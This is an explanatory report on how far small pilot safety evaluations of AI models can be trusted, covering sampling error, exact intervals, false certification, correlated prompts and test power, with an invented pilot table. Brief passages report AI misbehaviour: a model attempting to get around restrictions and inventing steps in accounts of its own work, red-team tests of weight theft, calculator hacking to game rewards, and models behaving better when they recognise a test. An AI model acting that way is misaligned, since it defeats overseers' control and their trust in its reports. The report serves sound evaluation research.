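# How far small pilot safety evaluations can be trusted to guide deployment decisions

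## Pilot safety evaluations and the decisions they inform

A safety evaluation of an AI model tests how often, or how readily, the model produces something harmful. Testers send it prompts, such as requests for help with a crime or questions from someone in distress, and grade its responses. A pilot evaluation is a small first test, usually with tens or hundreds of prompts. Some teams run one to learn whether and how to test further, by checking whether the prompts make sense, whether the graders agree, and how long the work takes. Others use the early results to guide a decision about the model itself, in which case the results need to be much more reliable.

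The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran an exploratory pilot, ARIA 0.1, to try out a way of combining annotators' labels of chatbot dialogues into risk scores (NIST, 2025). It covered three kinds of chatbot: a television guide that must not give away plots, a meal planner and a travel planner. The scripted part had 16 prompts in all. Human testers added attacks and ordinary conversations, and annotators labelled 508 dialogues. NIST warned against comparing its example scores across applications.

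Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot was closer to real decisions. AI Verify Foundation (2025), a non-profit owned by the country's media and technology regulator, matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Nearly all the applications already had users, though some had only a limited group. Two testers ran tens or hundreds of thousands of cases, but most used a few hundred because deciding what to test, and how, had taken up most of the available time.

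### From prompts to a harm rate

AI Verify Foundation divides test design into four choices: the risk, the metric, the dataset and the evaluator. For a Malaysian customer-service chatbot, the risk was content that would offend religious, cultural or racial sensitivities, and the testers wrote attacks specific to that setting. For a road-safety chatbot, the testers had a language model generate representative questions from the document behind the application. Thirteen of the 17 pairs said they had difficulty finding or making suitable test data.

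Each prompt, scenario or task in the resulting set is an item. The system answers every item, and a judge, either a person or another language model, decides whether each answer is harmful or a refusal. The harm rate is the number of harmful answers divided by the number of answers. Judges cannot always decide. In ARIA 0.1, four annotators made 964 risk assessments. They answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times when asked whether the application had broken one of its rules. In the remaining cases, their answer to an earlier question had made this one unnecessary.

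In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that a model's harm rate depends on the model together with the method of provoking it, the scoring rule, the threat the testers have in mind and the way they sample answers. Changing any of the other factors changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. For example, a stricter judge who flags borderline answers will report a higher rate from the same transcripts. A harm rate is therefore meaningful only when reported with its prompt set, sampling method and scoring rule. It also doesn't cover everything a buyer cares about, since a chatbot that refused every request would have a harm rate of zero. At Changi Airport in Singapore, the testers also measured how many of the requests that the airport's assistant refused were ones it should have answered.

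### What people decide with the results

A company can use pilot results to decide whether to release or delay a system, add a safeguard such as an output filter, open the service in a new language, pick one model over another, or pay for more testing. The decision to release or delay usually depends on whether one model's harm rate is below some ceiling. Picking between models depends on the difference between two rates, which is harder to estimate precisely than either rate alone. Opening a service in Swahili, or adding a filter for that language, may depend on a single cell, meaning one model tested in one language (or one harm category) with its own count of items and harmful answers. Paying for more testing requires the least evidence, only some sign that there is something worth investigating.

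In 2026, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour testing window before letting its staff use Claude Mythos Preview as an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools. The company held the model back from its internal coding tools while a team ran roughly a dozen lightweight assessments in parallel. The assessments included automated audits of behaviour, attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights (the files that make up the trained model), and a replay of a week of real coding prompts. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the findings and lifted the block.

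The most concerning behaviours that Anthropic saw in this model emerged after those 24 hours, when it monitored the model's use by staff. Anthropic attributes the gap partly to limited realism, because its automated auditor struggled to simulate very long working sessions and the small group of testers covered a narrow range of situations. Many of the worst behaviours were also rare, so catching them takes a large number of transcripts. In later internal use, the company's monitoring flagged attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 completions. Someone who read 1,000 completions at that rate would most likely see none.

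The testers still caught some early signs of trouble during the window, including made-up steps in the model's accounts of its own work, and Anthropic judged the exercise worth repeating. The company described it as a "coarse go/no-go check", which seems about right. The window could rule out blatant and frequent failures, and the decision to proceed also relied on monitoring to find the rest.

### Sampling error

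Even with perfect prompts and a perfect judge, a test's result depends partly on chance. Suppose a model's true harm rate is 10%, meaning that 10% of its answers would be harmful over an endless supply of prompts of the same kind. A tester who draws 50 of those prompts should expect 5 harmful answers, but will get exactly 5 only about 18% of the time. There is an 11% chance of 2 or fewer and a 12% chance of 8 or more, so two careful testers could report 4% and 16% for the same model. The binomial distribution describes this variation when each answer is either harmful or not and the prompts are drawn independently.

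The standard error gives the typical size of this luck. For a rate p measured on n independent items it is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If 5 of 50 answers are harmful, the estimated rate of harmful answers is 0.10 and its standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90/50), or about 4.2 percentage points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The textbook 95% interval, which Miller (2024) recommends for language-model tests in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate. Here the measured rate is 10%, so the interval runs from 1.7% to 18.3%. The "95%" means that over many repeated samples, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true rate. With 500 items and the same measured rate, the interval would shrink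 to between 7.4% and 12.6%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that confidence intervals based on the normal approximation fail to convey the real uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. For example, with 1 harmful answer in 50, the lower end of the 95% interval is about minus 2%, which is impossible for a rate. Exact intervals avoid this problem, and they matter most when a test finds no harmful answers.

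Evaluators usually compare two models with a significance test, which calculates how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear if the two true rates were equal. By convention, the gap is statistically significant if that probability is below 5%. Suppose one model gives 5 harmful answers out of 50 and another gives 10 out of 50. Although the second rate is double the first, the difference isn't statistically significant, because a gap at least that wide would appear by chance roughly 16% of the time between two equally harmful models, if the two sets of answers are independent. In a fictional example from Miller, a developer must choose between two models for coding and mathematics. One model leads on two of the three tests, but the only statistically significant gap is on the third, a set of 5,000 questions, where the other model leads.

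A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. If the true rates were 10% and 20%, a comparison with 50 independent items per model would reach significance a little under 30% of the time. More than two-thirds of the time, testers would report "no significant difference" even though one model is harmful twice as often as the other. Sample-size formulas reverse this calculation to give the number of items a team needs for the power it wants.

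### Three questions that need different samples

Interpreting a pilot evaluation requires a clear idea of what its sample represents, but evaluators often don't state this. A pilot might be meant to measure how a model performs on the specific items tested, how it would perform on similar items, or how models in general behave.

A company may want to know how a new version of a model handles 50 particular prompts that caused trouble last year. It is asking only about those prompts, so their selection adds no random error. Results can still vary between runs, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, attributes such variation to the sampling of answers, hardware, randomness in the test environment and the evaluation procedure itself. The company can address this variation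 by giving the model the same prompts repeatedly.

More often, the 50 prompts stand in for a much larger set that nobody has written down. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also include the uncertainty from which questions happened to be chosen. As a result, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed benchmark but not across the wider universe, according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work.

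Collecting several answers to each question only partly reduces the uncertainty about how a model would perform on the wider universe of questions. Miller works through a case in which questions range evenly from very easy to very hard. Taking two answers per question instead of one removes a third of the variance (the square of the standard error), and further repetition can never remove more than two thirds in total. The rest comes from the choice of questions, so the tester has to find new ones to reduce it. Translations of existing questions are a poor substitute. The mathematics test MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems, each in several languages, and a model that fails a problem in one language tends to fail it in others. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error on real results rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points.

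Test prompts also differ from what users will type. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Adding more prompts of the same kind would not make a test more representative of real use. The comparison covered ordinary users, so it doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble those of a determined attacker.

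Claims about language models in general need a sample of models. Testing four models on 10,000 prompts each shows a lot about those four, but the sample size for a claim about all language models is still four. The same problem arises with products such as AI toys. The US consumer group PIRG tested seven toys with built-in chatbots for its 2026 report and found that some would discuss sexual topics, according to *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026). *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that within weeks Amazon was taking down most children's toys of this kind. Amazon also told PIRG that sellers must now get approval in advance, according to *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026). A single bad conversation is reason enough to pull the toy that produced it,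 even without a harm rate. Removing toys that nobody had tested, however, means generalising from a few products to a category. That may well be a sensible precaution with young children, but the tests alone can't fully justify it, and Amazon was also responding to a letter from more than 150 organisations and experts.

### An invented pilot

The numbers below are invented and are used again in later calculations. A company is considering four models, A to D, for a service in four languages. Its testers write 50 prompts, translate them, and give them all to every model in every language, collecting one answer per prompt each time. This produces 800 answers in 16 cells, one for each combination of model and language. Each cell shows the number of harmful answers out of 50.

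| Invented pilot | A | B | C | D | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 15 of 200 (7.5%) |
| French | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 15 of 200 (7.5%) |
| Hindi | 3 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 18 of 200 (9.0%) |
| Swahili | 4 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 29 of 200 (14.5%) |
| All languages | 10 of 200 (5.0%) | 17 of 200 (8.5%) | 21 of 200 (10.5%) | 29 of 200 (14.5%) | 77 of 800 (9.6%) |

Most people who look at this invented table will draw the same three conclusions. The first is that model A is the safest, because it has the lowest or joint-lowest count in every language and its overall rate is about a third of D's. The second is that Swahili is the least safe language, because all four models have their highest counts in it and its rate is nearly double the English rate. The third is that D's result in Swahili is alarming, because 10 of its 50 answers (20%) were harmful, compared with under 10% across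 the whole pilot.

A manager could act on these results immediately by buying A, postponing the Swahili launch, and ruling out D, but the invented counts may not justify any of these decisions. The case for A rests on only 50 prompts, each repeated in four languages. The case for postponing the Swahili launch rests on four models and one set of translations, if the claim is about the language in general and not just these four systems. The case against D rests on its Swahili result, a single cell that stood out because it was the highest of sixteen.

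## What a count of harmful answers says about one model

In the invented pilot, model A gave 1 harmful answer to the 50 French prompts, a rate of 2%. The textbook interval runs from below zero, which is impossible, to 5.9%, which is also misleading. It uses the normal approximation, which assumes that estimates scatter evenly around the true rate. When that rate is near zero, they can't, because a count can land far above its expected value but never below zero.

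The exact 95% interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. Its upper end, about 10.7%, is the true rate at which a count of 1 or fewer in 50 would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its lower end, about 0.05%, is the rate at which a count of 1 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. Model A's harm rate in French could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about one in 2,000 to about one in ten. The average across the whole invented pilot, 9.6%, falls inside that range, so the French count alone doesn't establish that A is better than average.

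*PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, reports exact intervals for its safety results. Human raters found that 3 of 90 cases involving Claude fell below a minimum safety standard, or 3.3% (interval 0.7% to 9.4%). Across all the models, 13 of 360 cases fell below it, or 3.6% (interval 1.9% to 6.1%). The two rates are almost the same, but the second interval is about half as wide because it is based on four times as many cases.

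### When a test finds nothing

If the true harm rate is p, the probability that n independent answers are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the harm rate after a clean run:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 50 items the bound is 5.8%. For 520 items, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests called AdvBench, it is 0.57%, or one in 174. For 2,100 items it is 0.14%, or one in 701. The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It gives 6% for 50 items and is nearly exact for the larger samples. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were then claiming zero deaths or even zero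 complications from keyhole operations.

This bound puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. A two-sided exact interval for 0 in 50 extends to 7.1%, so a report should specify whether it uses a one-sided bound or a two-sided interval.

An upper bound is also a poor estimate of a model's harm rate. Suppose a manager compares a model that gave 50 clean answers with another that gave 500, and treats the bounds of 5.8% and 0.6% as their harm rates. The first model looks ten times as harmful, although only the test lengths differ. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that bounds chosen for caution can backfire in this way when people use them in later calculations. It recommends stating openly what is already known, such as the rates of similar models, and combining that with the new data.

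### False certification

The formula (1 − p)^n also gives the probability of false certification, where a test finds no harmful answers although the true rate is unacceptable. The table below shows some of Kaur's values for this probability across a range of test sizes, plus a column for 50 prompts calculated the same way.

| True harm rate | 50 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
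|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.5% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model that gives a harmful answer once in 100 times would pass a 50-item test more often than not. To keep the chance of wrongly certifying a model below 5%, testers need 299 items with no harmful answers to rule out a 1% harm rate, and 2,995 to rule out 0.1%. Seven of the eight test suites that Kaur examined have at least 299 items, but the largest has 2,100. Most of these suites are therefore big enough to rule out fairly common harms in one model, but Kaur calculates that none can reliably distinguish a model with a 1% harm rate from one with a 0.5% rate.

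### How much a clean run should change someone's mind

Kaur measures the strength of a clean run with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. Let p_u be a harm rate that would count as unsafe and p_s a rate that would count as acceptable. The likelihood ratio for n harmless answers in a row is

[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n.

The new odds that the model is unsafe are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence that the model is acceptable.

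Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the unsafe one. Suppose a model gives 520 answers, all clean, and an evaluator wants to know whether its harm rate is 1% or 0.5%. That result is 0.073 times as likely at 1% as at 0.5%, so an evaluator who started with the two rates equally likely should now put the chance of the higher one at about 7%. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the chance of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%. Cutting the odds of the higher rate tenfold takes 458 clean answers in the first case and 4,602 in the second. How large a cut is enough depends on the consequences of a wrong decision.

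One harmful answer among n has a likelihood ratio of (p_u/p_s) × [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^(n − 1). Kaur works out a crossing rate at which this result and a clean run carry equal weight. If r is p_s divided by p_u, the crossing rate is roughly

ln(1/r)/(2n(1 − r)),

or 0.13% for 520 prompts and r = 0.5. When the unsafe rate is lower than this, a single failure outweighs a clean run. At 0.1%, for instance, one failure multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 1.54, while a clean run multiplies them by 0.77. At higher rates the clean run is the stronger evidence.

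At an unsafe rate of 1%, an evaluator would expect about five harmful answers in 520, so finding only one is good news, though finding none is better. One failure in 520 counts against the model only when the unsafe rate is below about 0.27%, twice the crossing rate. The same reasoning applies to A's single harmful answer in French, which favours a true rate of 5% over 10% by about seven to one.

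Sometimes the question is whether a model can do something at all, such as give working instructions for a nerve agent. One reproducible example is enough to show that it can. Finding no examples in a run is almost no evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a model that succeeds only rarely would probably produce none either.

### Harms too rare to count

The number of clean answers needed is inversely proportional to the harm rate. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 answers, keeping the chance of wrongly certifying a model below 5% takes almost 300,000 clean answers. Kaur assumes that nobody can feasibly run more than 100,000 independent trials. If the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean run of that length can't even halve the odds that the model has it. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is this rare, but argues that for harms that might be, such as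 help with biological weapons, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

The limit of 100,000 is based on an assumed budget, and a large developer can exceed it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. Samples of that size can detect rarer harmful answers, but some will still be too rare to find, and the judge's mistakes become a serious problem. If one answer in 100,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the judge will raise about 100 false alarms for every real case.

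*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate rare harms without relying on a plain count. Researchers alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this unsafe version, and then use importance sampling, which weights each answer by how probable it is under the original model relative to the altered one. With 500 samples, they can estimate a harm probability of around 1 in 10,000 for a given query. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time. The method requires access to the model's internals and an unsafe version that resembles the original closely enough.

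*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small test to a larger deployment. It measures how the probability of a harmful answer rises from the worst 1% to the worst 0.1% of 1,000 test queries, then extends that trend to the worst 0.001%, or about one query in a deployment of 100,000. The forecasts held up across several kinds of harm but can be sensitive to the choice of test queries.

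### Judges and assumed rates

These calculations bound the harm rate only under a fixed scoring rule. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating the same harmful requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check only looked for refusal phrases. When a language model graded the answers, the success rate was 50%.

A judge that misses harmful answers makes a clean run look better than it is. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, in Google's Gemini models. On 73 responses that people had also rated, the automated judge missed 3 of the 9 that people considered sycophantic. If a judge misses a third of harmful answers, 299 clean verdicts rule out true rates above about 1.5%, rather than 1%. But nine cases are far too few to measure the miss rate well, and the exact confidence interval runs from 7% to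 70%. Keough also deliberately picked responses on which the judge's repeated votes disagreed, so the judge may do better on ordinary responses.

The harm rates in Kaur's calculations are also assumptions. Published estimates for the most capable models are sparse, and the calculations use only the number of prompts from each benchmark. An evaluator can use the false-certification table to see what a clean run would mean at each harm rate, but not to find out which of those rates applies to the model being tested.

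### Why 800 answers are not 800 trials

The formulas also assume that trials are independent. The 800 answers in the invented pilot come from only 50 prompts, each given to four models in four languages. A prompt that gets a harmful answer from model A in French is probably more likely than average to get one from model B in Hindi, because some requests are harder to handle safely than others.

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this similarity as the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between prompts. At ρ = 0, two answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts. At ρ = 1, all 16 answers to a prompt are the same, either all harmful or all harmless. If each prompt has m answers, the variance of the overall harm rate is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor called the design effect:

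1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of answers divided by the design effect, and it tells us how many independent answers would carry as much information. Keough collected 8,830 answers to 350 prompts and found a ρ of 0.171, which gives a design effect of 5.15 and an effective sample size of about 1,716. The study's confidence intervals should therefore have been about 2.3 times as wide.

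With the same ρ, the 800 answers in the invented pilot would give about as much information as 224 independent answers. The approximate 95% interval for the overall harm rate of 9.6% would widen from 7.6–11.7% to 5.8–13.5%. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, ρ was 0.258, and 2,400 answers to 120 prompts were equivalent to 407 independent answers. With that ρ, the invented pilot's 800 answers would be equivalent to only 164.

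However many times testers repeat a prompt, its answers provide no more information than 1/ρ independent answers would. At ρ = 0.171, the limit for 50 prompts is about 292 independent answers. The same limit applies when a judge rates the same item repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that on one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item by the same model provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

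This correction applies to an overall rate. It doesn't apply to a single cell of the invented pilot, which has only one answer per prompt. It would also be wrong for comparing models that answered the same prompts, because sharing prompts makes the comparison more precise.

Prompts within a cell can still resemble one another. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 variants of each question, generated from the same underlying rule. The correlation within a rule was about 0.9, so the benchmark carried only about as much information as 130 independent questions. Safety tests have a milder version of this problem because they often include many variations on one attack. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) grouped prompts with similar meanings within each of four sets of attacks. Counting every prompt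 as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. These factors may be too high, because the paper's model assumes that all prompts in a group have exactly the same success rate.

The effective sample size is useful for estimating the width of an interval but poorly suited to the clean-run formula, which needs a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model instead. In this model, each group of related items has its own harm rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and the number of harmful answers within the group is binomial. The spread of the beta distribution determines ρ.

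Suppose a test has 300 items in 30 families of ten, with a within-family correlation of ρ = 0.1, and the model's true harm rate is 1%. If the items were independent, the chance of seeing no harmful answers would be 4.9%. The beta-binomial model, which accounts for the correlation, gives 12%, so even this modest correlation more than doubles the risk of false certification. The shortcut of putting the effective sample size into (1 − p)^n gives 20%, which overstates the risk and so errs on the side of caution.

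### Counting prompts, answers and campaigns

Evaluators can also confuse the units they are counting. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card, or technical report, for Claude 2. Anthropic tested the model on 328 harmful prompts and reported four cases in which a response scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Four of 328 prompts is 1.2%, with an exact interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and users care about how often an answer is harmful.

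The card includes no count of harmful answers. If a prompt counted as a failure whenever at least one of its five answers was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful answers, a rate between 0.24% and 1.22%. The card reports that one prompt disrupted the model in about half of its samples.

Under that counting rule, the failure rate for prompts also depends on how many answers the tester draws. A prompt that produces a harmful answer 10% of the time has a 10% chance of counting as a failure if the tester draws one answer, and a 41% chance if the tester draws five. Two models with the same score are therefore not equally safe if one was tested with five answers per prompt and the other with one. Single answers are also unreliable for classifying individual prompts. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict from one Llama 3.1 8B answer differed from the majority verdict of 20 answers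 on about 7.5% of prompts.

In an adaptive attack, an expert might send a model 100 messages, revising each in light of the last reply, and never get a harmful answer. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, because each message depends on the earlier ones and a bad opening idea can spoil the rest. A second trial would mean starting again with a different expert or random seed and carrying nothing over.

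One attack campaign can nevertheless provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary prompts. Kaur uses made-up rates to illustrate this, supposing that a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Ordinary prompts would need to produce about 4,400 answers, none of them harmful, to cut the odds as much when distinguishing a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough to make a failed attack reassuring.

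To learn how well a campaign tells dangerous models from acceptable ones, testers have to estimate how often it succeeds against acceptable models and against a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur found that almost no laboratory reports the rate for the reference model. Even that rate could mislead if the model under test recognises the evaluation and behaves better than usual.

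### Test prompts and real use

A clean run gives no evidence about kinds of prompts that the test leaves out. Suppose a model becomes harmful only late in long conversations with distressed users, and the test consists of single questions. The model could pass a million of these and still cause harm in most of its conversations on a crisis line. Kaur points out that a clean result puts no upper limit on the harm rate in deployment unless there is some reason to think the test resembles real use.

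A test can also make a model look worse than it is in everyday use. Anthropic's announcement *Claude 2* mentions an internal test on a "large representative set of harmful prompts". Even if such a set is representative of harmful requests, most users rarely make such requests, so the failure rate on it will probably be higher than across all conversations.

Williams and colleagues tried to make the test prompts match real use. They took conversations from an earlier ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after release the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model. They compared their forecasts with those from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which were chosen because they had caused problems before. When the frequency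 of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, their forecasts got the direction of the change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for forecasts from the difficult prompts.

For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay where it had been for the previous model, partly because many of the rates barely changed. It also badly underestimated one behaviour, calculator hacking, which is a way of gaming the training reward. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

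Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as in the software tools available to the model, and less to the conversations themselves. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Their sample also left out business customers and conversations with file attachments, so it wasn't fully representative even of ChatGPT. Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private logs, but the team found that forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, were still informative, though weaker.

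## How many items a comparison of two models needs

A company choosing between two models needs to know the difference between their harm rates. Both rates have sampling error, and when the samples are independent, the variances add. With n items per model and true rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n).

If the two rates are similar, the standard error of their difference is about 1.4 times the standard error of either one. The difference is also usually smaller than the rates, so a comparison estimates a smaller quantity with more noise.

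### The sample-size formula

By the usual 5% convention, testers call a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that size, the measured one would fall short about half the time, and the power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because a normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value only 20% of the time. The true difference must therefore be 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives the number of items per model:

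n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)².

For harm rates of 5% and 10%, the term in square brackets is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375. Dividing by 0.05² gives 55, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 430 items per model to tell the two rates apart. With the 50 items in each cell of the invented pilot, the power would be only about 16%. Smaller differences take many more items to detect, and telling 5% from 6% takes more than 8,000 per model.

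If the number of items is fixed, the same formula gives the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true difference that the test would detect 80% of the time. The table shows how high the worse model's harm rate must be for the test to detect the difference that often, given the better model's rate.

| Items per model | Better model at 5% | Better model at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24% (19 points higher) | 32% (22 points higher) |
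| 100 | 17% (12 points higher) | 25% (15 points higher) |
| 250 | 12% (7 points higher) | 19% (9 points higher) |
| 500 | 9.6% (4.6 points higher) | 16% (6 points higher) |

The figures for 50 items are rough because the normal approximation is poor when one model is expected to fail only two or three times. Exact tests usually need a somewhat larger gap between the models. A 50-item test can detect that one model is several times as harmful as the other, but it will usually miss a model that is only twice as harmful.

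Published safety studies have similar limits. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models become less safe inside scaffolds, the software that turns a model into an agent. When planning the study, Gringras calculated that 500 cases per group would detect a drop of about 5.8 points from a safety score of 90%. This is close to the table's figure for a 10% harm rate.

Low power was already common in language research before chatbots. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests on which researchers competed for the top score. The smallest test they examined, WNLI, had 147 items and a minimum detectable effect of about 5.3 points, but papers claiming a new record on it reported an average gain of only 1.7 points. They estimated that only 46% of the published comparisons they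 collected had adequate power. They also warn that significant results from underpowered tests tend to exaggerate the true difference.

Card and colleagues advise against calculating power from the difference a test has just measured, because a small measured difference always makes the test look underpowered and a large one makes it look adequate. Testers should instead choose the smallest difference that would change their decision, preferably before collecting any answers, and calculate the test's power to detect it.

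### How much power existing safety tests have

Kaur calculated the power of eight published test suites to detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. For each test size, Kaur simulated 8,000 comparisons, drawing each model's number of harmful answers at random and then running a significance test. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. It was 22.6% for AdvBench and 18.7% for HarmBench, both widely cited.

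Detecting a halving of the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts per model, compared with the 299 clean answers that rule out a 1% harm rate in a single model. The 3,679 figure is for a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement and uses a critical value of 1.645 instead of 1.96. A two-sided test would need 4,670. The suites have more power when harmful answers are common, and half of them have adequate power to detect a halving from 8%.

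These percentages depend only on the number of prompts and the assumed harm rates, so they do not rank the suites. The 250 XSTest prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so neither measures how often a model gives harmful answers. The simulation treats prompts as independent, which usually overstates the power.

Kaur's simulation pessimistically assumes that the two models' results are unrelated. In practice, testers usually give both models the same prompts, and they can use this to make the comparison more precise.

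### Comparing answers to the same prompts

Some prompts are more likely than others to draw a harmful answer from any model. If two models get different prompts, one may look worse just because it got harder ones. A paired comparison removes much of this luck by comparing the models item by item. The variance of the difference on one item is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The covariance is positive when the models tend to fail on the same items, and the more their failures overlap, the more precise the comparison. An analyst who ignores the pairing and adds the variances will then overstate the uncertainty.

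For answers that are either harmful or harmless, the calculation depends on discordant items, those on which exactly one of the two models gives a harmful answer. If d is the share of discordant items and δ is the difference between the harm rates, the variance is d − δ², and the number of items needed is roughly

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²)/δ².

If the failures of the models with harm rates of 5% and 10% are unrelated, 14% of items will be discordant and the test still needs about 430 items. If the other model also fails half of the prompts that the safer model fails, the number falls to about 310. If it fails all of them, the number falls to about 150.

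The standard significance test for paired results is McNemar's (1947). *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact version to check whether a faster or compressed model has become less accurate than the original. The test uses only the items on which the two models disagree. If the models are equally good, each of these items is equally likely to go against either of them. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, calculated from the binomial distribution.

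In the invented pilot, model A gave harmful answers to 2 of the 50 English prompts and model D to 6. An unpaired exact test gives p = 0.27. If one prompt drew harmful answers from both models, pairing the results by prompt lowers the p-value only slightly. A then failed alone on one prompt and D alone on five, and six coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 22% of the time. Even if D also failed on both of the prompts that A failed, D would have failed alone on only four prompts, and p would be 0.125.

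No arrangement of these eight failures could make the English result significant. A two-sided exact test needs at least six discordant items, all in the same direction, to give a p-value below 5%. We therefore can't conclude from the English prompts alone that A is safer than D, even though D's measured rate is three times as high.

### When pairing helps

Pairing saves the most items when failures are common and the two models behave alike. Kübler and colleagues report that a model and its compressed version typically have accuracy of around 50% and get different results on about 10% of items. Ignoring the pairing would then make the standard error about 2.2 times too large. To detect a five-point drop, a paired test would need about 310 items and an unpaired one about 1,560. The researchers detected a drop of only 0.79 points in a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B across several datasets,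 with a p-value of about 0.00002.

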